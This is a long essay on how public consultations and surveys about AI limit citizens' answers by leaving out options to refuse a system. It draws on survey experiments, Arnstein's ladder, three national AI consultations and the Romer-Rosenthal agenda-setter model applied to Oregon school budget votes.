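# How the design of public consultations on AI limits the answers citizens can give

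## What a consultation on AI asks, and who writes the question

In a public consultation, a government, company or other body asks people outside it for their views on a decision it is making. Governments have consulted the public on national AI strategies, copyright and police use of facial recognition, and companies that build AI models have asked the public how those models should behave. The sponsor, the body that pays for the consultation, usually also writes the question, and so strongly influences which answers people can give.

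Critics complain that sponsors let people say how AI should come into schools, offices or police work, but not that it should stay out. *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, published in the newsletter demnext, reports a version of this complaint from Claudia Chwalisz, a specialist in citizen deliberation. She said that AI companies keep control of the agenda and that key questions are "often off the table".

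### Three forms of consultation

In an open call, the sponsor, typically a ministry or public agency, publishes a document with questions, and anyone may reply before a deadline. Respondents therefore select themselves. In *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, the Harvard policy scholar Fung (2006) writes that people who join exercises open to all tend to be wealthier and better educated than the general public, and to hold stronger views or have a special interest.

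Under the UK government's *Consultation Principles 2018*, a department should state how many responses it received, explain what they contained and how they informed the policy, and publish this within 12 weeks or give a reason for the delay. The principles have no legal force. Departments should also avoid asking about matters on which they already have a final view. This rule can narrow consultations on AI, because a government that has already decided to use a system complies by asking only about safeguards. Asking such a narrow question may be honest, provided the department tells people that it has already decided the rest.

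A representative survey works the other way round: researchers pick the respondents, so that the sample resembles the population. Ministries, companies, universities and newspapers all commission surveys. GZERO Media (2026) reported on a large one by the British research firm Public First, which polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries and found that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. (A ranking of that kind gives the extent of worry. It leaves open whether the worried people would stop any particular use of AI.)

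After a survey, researchers' duties are mostly to readers, and respondents can expect little. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) is the professional body for survey researchers in the United States. Its *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) requires them to name the sponsor and the original funder and to publish the exact wording of questions, the response options and any relevant context that came before. According to AAPOR's *Standards best practices* (2022), surveys designed to "produce predetermined results" violate the association's ethics code. A careful reader can use the disclosures to discover that an answer was missing from the list, but not how many people would have picked it.

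The citizen panel is the smallest and slowest form. Organisers usually choose the members by lot, bring them together to hear evidence, and ask them to deliberate and make recommendations. Fung considers random selection the best guarantee that participants resemble the public. Public authorities sponsor most such panels, and the usual standard is a set of principles that the OECD, an intergovernmental body, published in 2020. Chwalisz's *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making* says the sponsor should phrase the task neutrally, as a plain-language question. Members should meet for at least four full days and hear from some speakers of their own choosing, and a team at arm's length from the sponsor should make the final decisions about how the process runs. The authority should publicly commit to "responding to or acting on" the recommendations. This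 commitment is firmer than those in the other two forms, but an authority can meet it by rejecting the recommendations and explaining why.

### Whether questions and how questions

Facial recognition in schools is one of demnext's examples of a democratic choice. "Should our schools use facial recognition to register pupils?" is a "whether" question, which lets people say a system should not be built, bought or used at all. "How long should our schools keep the images?" is a "how" question, which takes use as settled and asks about pace, conditions or safeguards. "How" questions are legitimate, and a school that already has the cameras needs an answer to this one. But it is misleading for a sponsor to ask only "how" questions and then report the result as if the public had also agreed to the system's use.

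People can answer the question of whether to use AI with more than a yes or no. One parent might want facial recognition kept out of schools for good. Another might accept it at the staff entrance but not in classrooms, or object only to a trial at the local school. A third might want a pause until some condition is met. Any explicit answer that means "not at all", "not here" or "not until" counts as a refusal option.

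A pause is easy to confuse with a strict rule, but the two have different results if the test never takes place. The school has no cameras under "No cameras until an independent test shows that they recognise all pupils equally well", but it has them under "Cameras, with an independent test every year". Two people who care equally about testing can therefore disagree about whether the school should have cameras.

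An invented example shows what happens when a consultation gives people no way to reject an AI system. A town consults 100 residents about a system that would sort applications for housing aid. Forty want no system, 35 want it with strict rules and 25 want it with loose rules. If the form leaves out the first option, 30 of the 40 opponents settle for strict rules as the closest option, and 10 settle for loose ones.

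| Answer | Residents choosing it, full list | Residents choosing it, refusal removed |
|---|---|---|
| No system | 40 | not offered |
| System with strict rules | 35 | 65 |
| System with loose rules | 25 | 35 |

The town can now report that residents favour strict rules by 65 to 35, with nobody opposed. These figures are accurate, but they omit the largest single group, the residents who would rather have had no system. Nearly half of the apparent supporters of strict rules belong to that group.

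The town's decision may still be right, since 60 residents wanted the system in some form and strict rules may well be the best compromise. But in a neighbouring town, 55 residents might want no system, 25 strict rules and 20 loose ones. If 40 of the 55 settle for strict rules and 15 for loose ones, the published result is again 65 to 35, even though a majority wanted no system. Readers cannot distinguish the two towns from the published figures alone. Survey researchers have run experiments to test how people actually respond when an answer is removed.

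### Where an option can be lost

A consultation can lose an answer by removing it from a list, but also through the question, the briefing material, or the coding and summary of responses.

The question can exclude an option before anyone has drafted an answer. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), a much-cited article on American urban and anti-poverty programmes, describes how officials gathered signatures for a neighbourhood service centre that would cost $2 million a year, without asking residents whether they needed one. The centre turned out to refer them to the same waiting lines at the same agencies as before.

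The answer list matters most when the questions are closed, meaning that the sponsor supplies the possible answers. The first town's question about whether to adopt a system could have been fairly worded and still have failed because it lacked a box marked "no system".

Briefing material limits answers less visibly, because people seldom ask for what they do not know they can have. Surveys paid for with anti-poverty funds kept finding that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds for their children. Arnstein doubted the finding, arguing that the women had answered without knowing their options and had assumed that a small request stood the best chance. If they had known that free prepaid health insurance was possible, they might have ranked playgrounds lower. An AI briefing that compares three systems but never describes the service without any of them could have a similar effect.

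Coding and summary come last. Coding means sorting free-text answers into categories so that staff can count or summarise them. Someone who writes "do not buy it" under a question about safeguards has given a clear answer, but if the coders have no category for refusal, they may file it under "concerns about safeguards", and the minister then reads that the public wants better safeguards.

Each of the three forms can limit answers at a different point. Responses to closed survey questions depend heavily on which options are listed. An open call with text boxes lets people write a refusal, but that refusal may be lost when the responses are coded. Panel members can voice a refusal in the room, so their answers depend more on their remit (the question and limits the sponsor sets) and on which speakers they hear.

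### Arnstein's ladder

A refusal may survive all four points and still have no effect on the decision. Arnstein's main subject was power over the decision. She had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. Her ladder ranks the forms of participation by how far citizens can determine the result, and it has eight rungs in three groups.

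| Rung | Group | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Residents govern a programme or institution |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Citizens hold the dominant say over a plan, or a veto |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Citizens and officials negotiate and share decisions |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Citizens advise; officials keep the right to decide |
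| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Officials invite opinions, with no assurance of using them |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Officials tell citizens about plans, mostly one way |
| 2. Therapy | Nonparticipation | Officials try to "cure" the participants |
| 1. Manipulation | Nonparticipation | Citizens sit on committees that rubber-stamp plans |

Arnstein classed consultation as tokenism because people who are consulted can speak but cannot make anyone heed them. She accepted that asking for opinions can be a legitimate step, but called it a "sham" when officials offer nothing further, because they can then show that they consulted without assuring citizens that their views will count. At a meeting in New Haven, 300 residents asked why they had had no part in drawing up a funding proposal. The organisers responded by taking a show of hands for and against each component, such as a health clinic,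 which an observer likened to "asking who favors motherhood". The residents had no chance to vote on their exclusion from drafting the proposal, which was what had angered them.

Her article also describes a more successful case, in which consultation, rung four, changed a plan in Denver. Planners had assumed that poor residents who shopped at overpriced local stores needed consumer education. Residents pointed out that the storekeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to replace the education programme with new credit institutions.

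By Arnstein's definitions, open calls and surveys belong on the consultation rung of her ladder. A citizen panel whose sponsor keeps the final decision would sit one rung higher, at placation, though she did not discuss panels chosen by lot. *Position* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) argues for a collective "right to AI". It applies the ladder to AI development and places users at informing or consultation "at best" under usual practice.

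Arnstein qualified her ladder more than many who borrow it do. She designed it to be provocative and called it a simplification. She wrote that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc, and that real programmes might need 150 rungs with less distinct boundaries. The ladder also leaves out the main obstacles to participation, including racism and paternalism among the powerful and the difficulty of organising a representative and accountable group among the powerless. Arnstein listed arguments against community control, including higher cost, fragmented services and the risk that local opportunists take over, and said that nobody should take them lightly.

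The main objection since then has been that a higher rung is not always better. Fung argued that the ladder combines a scale of how much influence people have with a judgement that more is preferable. In some settings, a consultative role suits the public better than full control. His own scheme separates the extent of authority from who takes part and how they deliberate. This separation matters for democracy because if a self-selected meeting gains the power to overrule an elected council, its members move up the ladder while everyone who stayed at home loses influence. Arnstein's reply, in effect, was that councils often represented poor districts badly. She cited Bedford-Stuyvesant in New York, which had 450,000 people and needed a lawsuit to get its first member of Congress in 1968.

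In health care, *The snakes and ladders of user involvement* (Tritter and McCallum, 2006) faulted the ladder for considering only power, when patients and professionals also bring different kinds of knowledge and some people value taking part for its own sake. The law may also rule out the top rungs. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Spectrum of engagement* notes that American agencies generally may not delegate their decisions.

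The ladder has a further limit in assessing the charge against AI consultations, because citizens' power and the range of answers they are offered can vary independently. A sponsor can put "no system" on a form and ignore everyone who ticks it, while voters whose decision is binding can still face a ballot that someone else has narrowed, as happened with school budgets in Oregon.

### The United States, Australia and Colombia compared

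*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) is the most direct attempt to place AI consultations on a scale of this kind. It compares three open calls from countries that publish the comments they receive. The US consulted in February and March 2024 on AI models whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download. Australia consulted on "safe and responsible AI" from June to August 2023. Colombia's science ministry opened a draft AI roadmap for comment for nine days in early 2024. For each call, the study examines how and when the government reached out, what background material it provided, whether it tried to reach a broad public, who replied, and whether there was evidence that officials used the replies.

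Turnout was tiny. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. That is about 19 responses per million inhabitants in Australia and fewer than two per million in the other countries, far below the one percent of the population that the study uses as an upper bound. Australia also held roundtables and an online town hall, with 549 attendances in all. Individuals sent 74 percent of the American comments, while academics supplied more than half of the Colombian ones. The American notice contained nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few.

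Aaronson and Moreno rated the governments on a spectrum adapted from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2). The original runs from "inform" through "consult", "involve" and "collaborate" to "empower", and they added "acknowledge" and "responsive" after "consult". All three countries reached "inform", "consult" and "acknowledge". Aaronson and Moreno rated none as "responsive", because they judged that none had really changed policy in response to the comments.

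The equal marks seem unfair to Australia. Its government published an interim response that matched public concerns to measures and linked the comments to a new temporary expert group. Colombia issued its final roadmap six days after the call closed and kept the draft's structure and content, although the ministry told the researchers that it had included relevant contributions. The US agency mentioned in its report that it had sought comment but did not show what difference the comments made. On IAP2's original spectrum, the Colombian and US governments arguably fell short even of "consult", because sponsors at that level promise feedback on how public input influenced the decision.

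None of the study's five questions concerns the answers that people could give. This omission matters in Colombia's case because the ministry had already settled on adoption in the document's title. It presented the document as a roadmap to guarantee the "ethical and sustainable adoption" of AI, and it told Aaronson and Moreno that the consultation was meant to "validate and enrich" the proposed innovation paths, problems, objectives and priorities. Wider publicity and a longer deadline would have brought in more replies, but to a question about how to adopt AI, not whether to.

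## Survey experiments on answers left off the list

Omitted-option bias distorted the published figures in both invented towns because the list lacked an answer that many residents would have chosen. Researchers can measure this distortion by asking two similar groups the same question and including the answer on only one group's list.

In a split-ballot experiment, researchers write two versions of a question and assign each respondent to one of them at random. Staff at Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, often do this, according to *Writing Survey Questions*, a guide to how the organisation works. Random assignment makes the two groups essentially alike, so any significant difference in their answers comes from the wording.

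Kalton and Schuman (1982) point out in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* that researchers can in principle check a person's stated wage against payroll records, but have nothing to check an opinion against. An experiment on opinions can therefore show how far the answers depend on the form of the question, but usually not which form is best. For example, if 30 percent of one half-sample pick "no system" when it is on the list, a list without that answer clearly hides some opposition, but the true share of opponents may not be 30 percent.

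### Lists compared with answers in people's own words

American survey researchers were already arguing in the 1940s about whether to give people a list of answers. One division of the US Bureau of Intelligence insisted on closed questions, which offer such a list, and another on open questions, which people answer in their own words. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, recounts that the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, who mediated, judged the two kinds of data about equally good and saw no reason to pay more for open questions. Closed questions became steadily more common afterwards.

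In 1979 Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published experiments that cast doubt on this judgement. In the first, which Kalton and Schuman review, one group answered the question "What would you most prefer in a job?" in their own words, and the other chose from a card with five answers.

| Answer on the card | Chose it from the card | Gave a comparable answer unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 12.4% | almost the same |
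| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | somewhat fewer |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| Important work, a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Anything else | about 1% | nearly 60% |

Most people who answered freely wanted something other than the five options on the card, such as satisfaction in the job (17.0 percent), pleasant or enjoyable work (15.4 percent) or particular working conditions (14.9 percent). The answers from the card alone would not reveal this, since 99 percent of people who were given the card chose one of its options.

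The two large gaps in the table may have different causes. Hardly anyone mentioned promotion unprompted, so the card probably reminded people of it. People who would have said they wanted to like their job may have chosen "accomplishment" because it was the closest option on the card. The free answers about stimulating work, satisfaction and enjoyment add up to 53.7 percent, close to the 59.1 percent who picked accomplishment. The data cannot confirm that people made this substitution, because different people answered the two versions.

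Schuman and Presser considered that their first list might have been a bad one, so they drew up another from the answers people had volunteered and ran the experiment twice more. The new list covered only 58 percent of the answers people gave in their own words, and the shares of people choosing the common categories still differed between the two versions of the question.

A sponsor can therefore leave answers out in good faith, even after careful preparation. Pew Research Center advises researchers to include all reasonable responses, but also to offer no more than four or five in most cases, because people struggle to keep more in mind. A sponsor may have to drop some reasonable answers to stay within that limit. But the limit is a weak excuse for leaving out a refusal option, which takes up only one line, since a ministry can foresee without a pilot study that some people will not want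 the system at all.

After the 2008 US presidential election, Pew asked people which single issue had mattered most in their choice of candidate. Some people heard five issues, read out in random order, and could volunteer another. Others heard no list and answered in their own words. With the list, 58 percent chose the economy, compared with 35 percent without it. Only 8 percent of those who heard the list gave an answer outside the five issues, compared with 43 percent of those who didn't.

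Schuman and Jacqueline Scott published a tougher test in *Science* in 1987. They offered people a list of national problems that almost nobody named unprompted, and most respondents chose one of them anyway. In a second test, on important events, few people named the invention of the computer on their own, but many picked it when it was on the list. The popularity of a listed answer is therefore poor evidence that people had it in mind before they saw the list.

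Experienced analysts are cautious about such percentages and, Kalton and Schuman write, prefer to compare groups, assuming that a distortion from the question will affect men and women, say, equally and so cancel out. The job experiment shows that the distortion sometimes does not cancel out. Men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement when they chose from the card, but not when they answered freely. Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, had already found from national samples that some changes to the form of a question mainly shift the percentages, while others may also alter the apparent link between an opinion and education. If a consultation on AI lacks a refusal option, its breakdown by age or schooling may be unreliable as well as its totals.

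### Why people keep to the list

Researchers have directly tested the explanation that people seldom volunteer an answer that is not on the list. According to Krosnick, they generally ignore the opportunity and select from the list "even if the best answer is not included". Since the two groups in Pew's election question were alike, around 43 percent of those who heard the list would presumably have given an unlisted answer without it. Only 8 percent did, which suggests that roughly four in five unlisted answers were lost, although people were free to give them. An "other" box at the end of a form on AI is therefore unlikely to capture many answers refusing AI if the list omits that option.

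The reason people behave like this is less certain. Krosnick describes research suggesting that respondents interpret a survey by the conventions of everyday conversation. A guest who hears a waiter offer tea or coffee assumes that there is no juice, and a resident who sees three kinds of safeguard may likewise assume that the town has already decided to use the system. Experiments on rating scales support the general idea. People give systematically different answers when researchers number a scale from −5 to +5 instead of 0 to 10, apparently because they assume that someone chose the numbers for a reason. Applying this finding to missing answers is an inference, because the experiments concern only scales.

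The idea that people then move to the nearest answer is also hard to test. In the invented town of the first section, most opponents of the system settled for strict rules. An experiment that gave each person one version of the question could show that strict rules lose support when refusal is on the list, but not which people would switch between the two. Researchers would have to ask the same people both versions, and the first answer might influence the second. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) faced this problem in a telephone survey for *Measuring Americans’ Issue Priorities*. They asked everyone two versions of a question, but analysed only the version that each person heard first.

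People with no suitable answer could also drop out. Interview surveys suggest that many answer regardless. Schuman and Presser asked about two proposed laws that few people could have heard of, and about 30 percent gave an opinion. When they added an explicit "no opinion" answer, this fell to 10 percent or less. But people in an interview are under some pressure to answer, unlike people looking at an online consultation. If an opponent of the system opens the form, finds only questions about safeguards and closes it, the results will contain no record of them.

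### Adding "no opinion", a middle answer or "neither"

When an answer is added to a list, some people choose it, and the balance among the old answers may or may not change. These two effects are easy to confuse.

Schuman and Presser found that when interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion at all, the share who said they had none typically rose by 20 to 25 percentage points. Among everyone else, the split between the remaining answers did not change significantly in most cases. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) reports an experiment in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, in which researchers added a "don't know" answer to a question about how courts treat criminals. They ran it in 1974 and again in 1982, and the second round generally repeated the results of the first.

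People who oppose a system know what they think, so a "don't know" box cannot replace an option to refuse the system. Including the box may even make a form look more complete than it is.

Offering a middle answer raised the share of neutral responses by 10 to 20 percentage points in experiments by Presser and Schuman, and by 15 to 49 points in a series by Kalton and others. The findings conflict on whether this changes the balance between supporters and opponents. Presser and Schuman found that the balance stayed the same because the new neutrals came proportionately from both sides, but it changed in two of Kalton's three experiments with a three-point scale.

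The same question arises when researchers let people answer "neither" instead of forcing a choice between two options. If "neither" draws evenly from both, the option that led before still leads. In that case, a sponsor who only wants to know which of two systems people prefer can safely use the forced choice. But the result can't support a claim that the public backs the winner, because it doesn't show how many people wanted neither.

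If "neither" would draw disproportionately from one of the other answers, leaving it out puts even their ranking in doubt. In that case, nobody can correct for the omission by assuming that the people who would have chosen "neither" split proportionately between the other answers. In the invented town, a proportionate split would have produced 58 to 42 for strict rules instead of 65 to 35.

In real surveys, the top-ranked answer often stays the same when the question format changes, but the order of the others is less stable. KFF's *What Issues Are Most Important To Voters in This Election?*, an analysis by an American health policy organisation, compared ratings of listed issues with answers in voters' own words. The economy came first in both. Among likely Republican voters, the federal deficit was rated second among the listed issues but barely reached the top five when people named an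 issue themselves. A consultation might likewise identify the most popular safeguard correctly but get the order of the rest wrong.

An interviewer can write down "neither" even if it is not among the listed answers, but a web form cannot record it without a box for it. When Pew moved its American surveys from telephone to online between about 2014 and 2020, results tended to shift more on questions where respondents had volunteered answers such as "neither" or "don't know" than on other questions.

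Kalton and Schuman report that it makes little difference whether researchers ask "Do you favour X?" or "Do you favour or oppose X?", presumably because people asked whether they favour something realise they may oppose it. A plain yes-or-no question about an AI system therefore works even if its wording is a little lopsided, which limits how far sponsors can be criticised for such questions. But naming a concrete alternative, as in "Do you favour X or Y?", often changes the results a good deal.

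A town might therefore find quite different support for an AI system if it asked people to choose between the system and two more caseworkers than if it asked only whether they favoured or opposed the system. Some would call the first question a fairer test, but others would say, as Kalton and Schuman do of several such experiments, that the alternative brings in new issues and changes the choice. The second view seems right where the town has no money for caseworkers. An answer counts as missing from the list only if the sponsor could have acted on it, which is nearly always true of keeping things as they are.

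### Open questions steer people too

Sponsors could instead let people answer in their own words. Krosnick is sympathetic to this approach and cites older studies in which open questions were more reliable and valid than closed ones. He also reports that two common worries about open questions, that inarticulate people would struggle and that people would mention whatever came to mind first, were largely unfounded. Kalton and Schuman are more cautious. They cite indirect evidence that a properly constructed list sometimes classifies people better than their free answers do.

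People also skip open questions more often than closed ones, both online and by telephone, according to Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*. Typing an answer takes more time and effort than picking one.

More seriously, the question itself narrows the answers, even when there is no list. Yeager and colleagues randomly assigned 906 American adults to four versions of a standard open question about the most important problem. The table shows the first problem people named.

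| What people had to name | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% | 222 |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% | 237 |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% | 211 |
| Most serious problem facing the world in the future if nobody stops it | 10% | 25% | 236 |

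Respondents saw no list and could write any answer, yet the environment went from almost no mentions to first place when the question's wording changed. Yeager and colleagues found the same pattern in a telephone survey of 1,005 adults, where the environment's share rose from 2 to 21 percent between the first wording and the last. In a third experiment, with a less representative online sample, they tried 12 wordings to see which words mattered. Changing "important" to "serious" while still asking about the country today left the environment at 1 percent.

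The four questions are about different things, so none of these results is the real level of concern about the environment. The results mislead when someone reads an answer to one question as an answer to another. For decades journalists and politicians have used the traditional question to measure what the public cares about, although it directs people's attention to the present and to their own country. A ministry that asks "How should schools use AI safely?" above an empty text box directs attention in much the same way. Some people will still write that schools should not use AI, but their number is a poor guide to how many would say so if asked whether schools should use it at all.

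Earlier questions add to the effect. Pew has found that people answering an open question are much more likely to mention ideas that appeared in earlier closed questions on the same subject. After ten questions on safeguards, people will probably write more about safeguards in a text box at the end of the form.

### AI surveys with and without a refusal option

Much of the older research on attitudes to AI asked how people felt about it. *What do the public think about AI?* (Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia, 2023) reviewed 30 studies, mostly from the UK, for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Fourteen were representative surveys, and the rest were mainly deliberative exercises, interviews and focus groups. Across the studies, people consistently believed that AI needs regulation. They supported some uses in science and health but worried about uses that determine people's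 access to jobs or benefits.

One of the surveys asked the British public about 17 technologies. People judged 11 of them somewhat or very beneficial, and nine in ten saw a benefit in using AI to detect the risk of cancer. However, 55 percent were somewhat or very concerned about virtual healthcare assistants, and 48 percent about robotic care assistants. A person who is very concerned about care robots might want a ban, a nurse in the room or just better testing, so the last two figures don't show how many people oppose the technologies. In a separate study where people could talk freely, participants came much closer to a refusal than any degree of concern could express, calling the use of such robots "a sad reflection" on a society that failed to value carers and the elderly.

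The review also cites a survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics that asked people to rate AI's effect on society on a scale from negative to positive. The most common answer was in the middle. Field Reid and colleagues take this as a sign that people see both benefits and risks, and interviews from several countries support them. But people also choose middle positions for other reasons. Krosnick notes that on some scales respondents assume a typical person belongs in the middle and place themselves near it, regardless of the labels. For the same reason, a scale that runs from "no regulation" to "strict regulation" could make moderate regulation look like the sensible public view. If the scale ran to "do not build it" instead, strict regulation would be nearer the middle and might well gain support.

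In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, included two refusal options in a survey on superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly surpass human abilities. Respondents could answer that such AI should never be developed, or that it should not be developed until it was proven safe. People who held these views could say so directly instead of having to express them as support for strict regulation.

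However, the wording "not until proven safe" can lead people towards refusal. Few people want anyone to build something unsafe, so the phrase appeals even to those who have hardly thought about stopping AI. Adding a single clause to a question can shift opinion substantially. In January 2003 Pew found that 68 percent of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, but only 43 percent did when the question mentioned that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. The phrase about safety may work similarly, by reminding people of a danger just as they decide. Adding the "never" and "not until" answers together also combines two groups who would disagree if AI were proven safe.

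A sponsor can get still more people to reject AI by asking them to agree or disagree with a statement. Schuman and Presser asked one group whether individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and another group whether social conditions are more to blame than individuals, each as a statement to agree or disagree with. In the first group 59.6 percent agreed, but in the second only 43.2 percent disagreed, although both answers put more blame on individuals. Similarly, "AI should not be used in schools" and "AI should be used in schools" could each win a majority in the same week.

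The main objection to putting refusal on the list is that doing so may create the opinion being measured. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that most citizens have no ready-made attitudes as specific as survey questions require, only a mix of partly consistent considerations. On this view, a refusal option brings the reasons for refusal to mind, and some people who choose it would have chosen strict rules just as happily. Schuman and Scott's experiments also support the objection, since almost any answer can be chosen more often when it is listed.

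The objection is sound, but it applies to every answer. Options for strict or loose rules also gain support from being listed, so a sponsor who omits refusal still influences people by giving that advantage only to answers that accept the system. Opposition to AI is also not merely a sign of ignorance. In the British survey of 17 technologies, people with degrees and those who felt better informed were less likely than others to see a benefit in facial recognition or in systems that assess eligibility.

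### What a direct test on AI would look like

A researcher could settle part of this dispute with a split-ballot experiment. Suppose a survey describes an AI system that would sort applications for housing aid. One random group of 1,000 people chooses between strict and loose rules for the system. Another 1,000 get the same question with a third answer, "The council should not use this system". With groups this size, a difference between them of more than about 4.4 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

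If adding the option to refuse the system cut support for strict rules from 60 to 40 percent and support for loose rules from 40 to 35 percent, the new option would have drawn 25 percent of the sample, four-fifths of it from strict rules. A council that had offered only the shorter list would then know that a good part of the support it found for strict rules had come from people who would refuse the system if they could.

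These would be net figures, so they might understate how many people would change their answers. In October 2003, Pew found that 37 percent of Americans favoured legal agreements giving gay couples the rights of married ones. The figure was 45 percent among people who had just answered a question about same-sex marriage, probably because the agreements now looked like a compromise. Strict rules could also look like a compromise if refusing the system were on the list, and could then gain some supporters of loose rules while losing opponents of the system to refusal.

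A third group could first answer whether they want the system at all and then choose between the rules, which would help to separate these effects. The researcher could see how many people rejected the system and which rules they then chose. A fourth group could see "not until independent tests prove it safe" in place of the flat refusal, to measure how much of the demand for a pause comes from the wording. The researcher should also record who skipped the question or abandoned the survey in each group, because opponents of the system may not answer if the list is shorter.

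## The power to choose the options: school budget votes in Oregon

Survey experiments measure how leaving out an answer option changes the published figures. Political scientists were arguing about whether the power to leave out options also changes the decision decades before any government consulted the public on AI.

In *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued that political institutions let some conflicts in and keep others out, and that choosing the alternatives is among the greatest powers anyone can hold. Bachrach and Baratz built on this claim in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). They argued that people exercise power openly when they win a decision, and less visibly when they uphold values and rules of procedure that keep an issue from coming up at all. Political scientists call the result a non-decision.

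When a council votes down a ban on facial recognition, anyone can look up how each member voted. But if only the police department can put police equipment on the agenda, and it never proposes a ban, there is no vote to record in the minutes.

Robert Dahl, who had studied power in New Haven, held that claims about a ruling elite should be tested against concrete cases in which people made key decisions. The main objection to the idea of non-decisions is that they provide no such cases, and a researcher who is allowed to count issues that never arose can find hidden power almost anywhere.

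New Haven's mayor worked with a citizens' commission that never vetoed his proposals. Dahl took this as evidence that the commission had practically no power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would dislike. They drew on Dahl's own account, which noted how skilled the mayor was at estimating what the commission would accept.

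The reply is a good one, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because the lack of vetoes is consistent with both accounts. Bachrach and Baratz also thought that people can dominate without knowing it, if nobody has ever seriously challenged them. Likewise, a ministry might leave the option of refusal off a form without anyone intending to suppress it. That is plausible, but even harder to test. A proper test needs a place where the rules state who may make proposals and what happens if voters reject them, and where some of this varies between districts.

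### A proposal that voters can only take or leave

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, found such a setting in local referendums on public budgets. Economists had usually assumed that these votes produce the budget the median voter wants. The median voter is the one in the middle when all voters are ranked by how much they would like to spend. When two candidates compete for a majority, each does best to offer that voter's preferred amount, since a rival could beat any other offer.

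Romer and Rosenthal's model removes competition by letting only one body, the agenda setter, make a proposal. Voters can only accept or reject it. If a majority rejects it, a fallback set in advance by law takes effect. The setter knows what voters want and tries to get as much spending as they will approve. This does not require bad faith, since a school superintendent may sincerely believe that the town would benefit from spending more on schools.

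The same reasoning works for AI. Suppose a town can set the use of AI in its services anywhere from 0 (nowhere) to 100 (everywhere possible). The median voter would like 40, the fallback is 10 and the proposer wants 100. Each voter prefers the option closer to their own ideal.

The fallback of 10 is 30 points below the median voter's ideal of 40, so this voter will accept anything up to 70, which is 30 points above the ideal. Everyone who wants more than 40 also prefers 70 to 10, and together with the median voter they make a majority. At exactly 70 the median voter is indifferent, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that indifferent voters vote yes. At 71 the median voter votes no and the proposal fails. The proposer therefore asks for 70 and gets it, although most voters would have preferred 40.

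| Fallback | Outcome | Distance from the median voter's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40 |
| 10 | 70 | 30 |
| 25 | 55 | 15 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 20 |

If the fallback is 40, the budget stays at 40, because that is the median voter's ideal amount and they will approve nothing higher. If the fallback is 60, a majority would prefer a smaller budget, but only the proposer can put a cut to the vote and has no reason to, so it stays at 60. The proposer does best with a fallback of 0, which voters dislike enough to approve 80.

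The proposer loses control of the result if others can add options to the ballot. If someone puts 45 up against 70, the median voter, who wants 40, will prefer 45 because it is 5 points away rather than 30. Everyone who wants less than 57.5 votes for 45, so it beats 70, and it would also beat the fallback of 10. Someone else could then propose 44, and further offers would bring the result down towards 40.

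Romer and Rosenthal concluded that voters may be better off if the setter can spend a certain amount without asking them, a result they called seemingly perverse. In the town, a rule that required a vote on any deployment would produce 80, while a rule that allowed up to 40 without a vote would produce 40. They applied this to plans in Congress for "zero-base" reviews, which were meant to weed out outdated programmes by requiring each one's whole budget to be justified afresh. An agency whose work nobody wanted to lose could use the threat of a zero budget to obtain a bigger one.

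The median voter does not always decide the result when preferences are less regular than in the town. Romer and Rosenthal give an example with three voters and an old bridge that a highway department wants to replace. Which voter is decisive changes several times as the condition of the old bridge improves. If the old bridge is bad enough, the voters approve a replacement so expensive that all three would have preferred a cheaper one.

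### What happened in Oregon

A school district in Oregon could spend up to a legal limit without a vote, but needed its voters' approval each year to spend more. This limit, the fallback, was roughly a base amount tied to the district's spending in 1916, increased by 6 percent each year. By 1971 each dollar of the base had grown to about 25 dollars, but many districts had a low base, and some had none, so their limit was still zero.

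Two otherwise similar districts could thus have very different fallbacks because of budgets set half a century earlier. This should not have affected spending if the median voter always prevailed, but districts with a lower fallback should have spent more if the threat worked. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) proposed this test but did not run it. In *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), they extended the theory to uncertain turnout and repeated votes.

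Two studies in 1982 found that an equation for school spending fitted the data better when it included the fallback. In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) then analysed spending and votes together in 111 districts that held budget elections in 1971, where the first proposal averaged $957 per student. They allowed for differences in family income, in the tax a household would pay for extra spending, and in the number of students per family.

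The clearest effect appeared around a threshold of $211 per student, the estimated minimum a district needed to keep its schools open. Districts with a fallback just below it proposed 14.3 percent more than districts just above it. The sample was small, and the standard error implies a range of roughly 4 to 25 percent. Closure was a real threat, because schools in some Oregon districts had closed for several months after voters refused to approve a budget, though this was rare.

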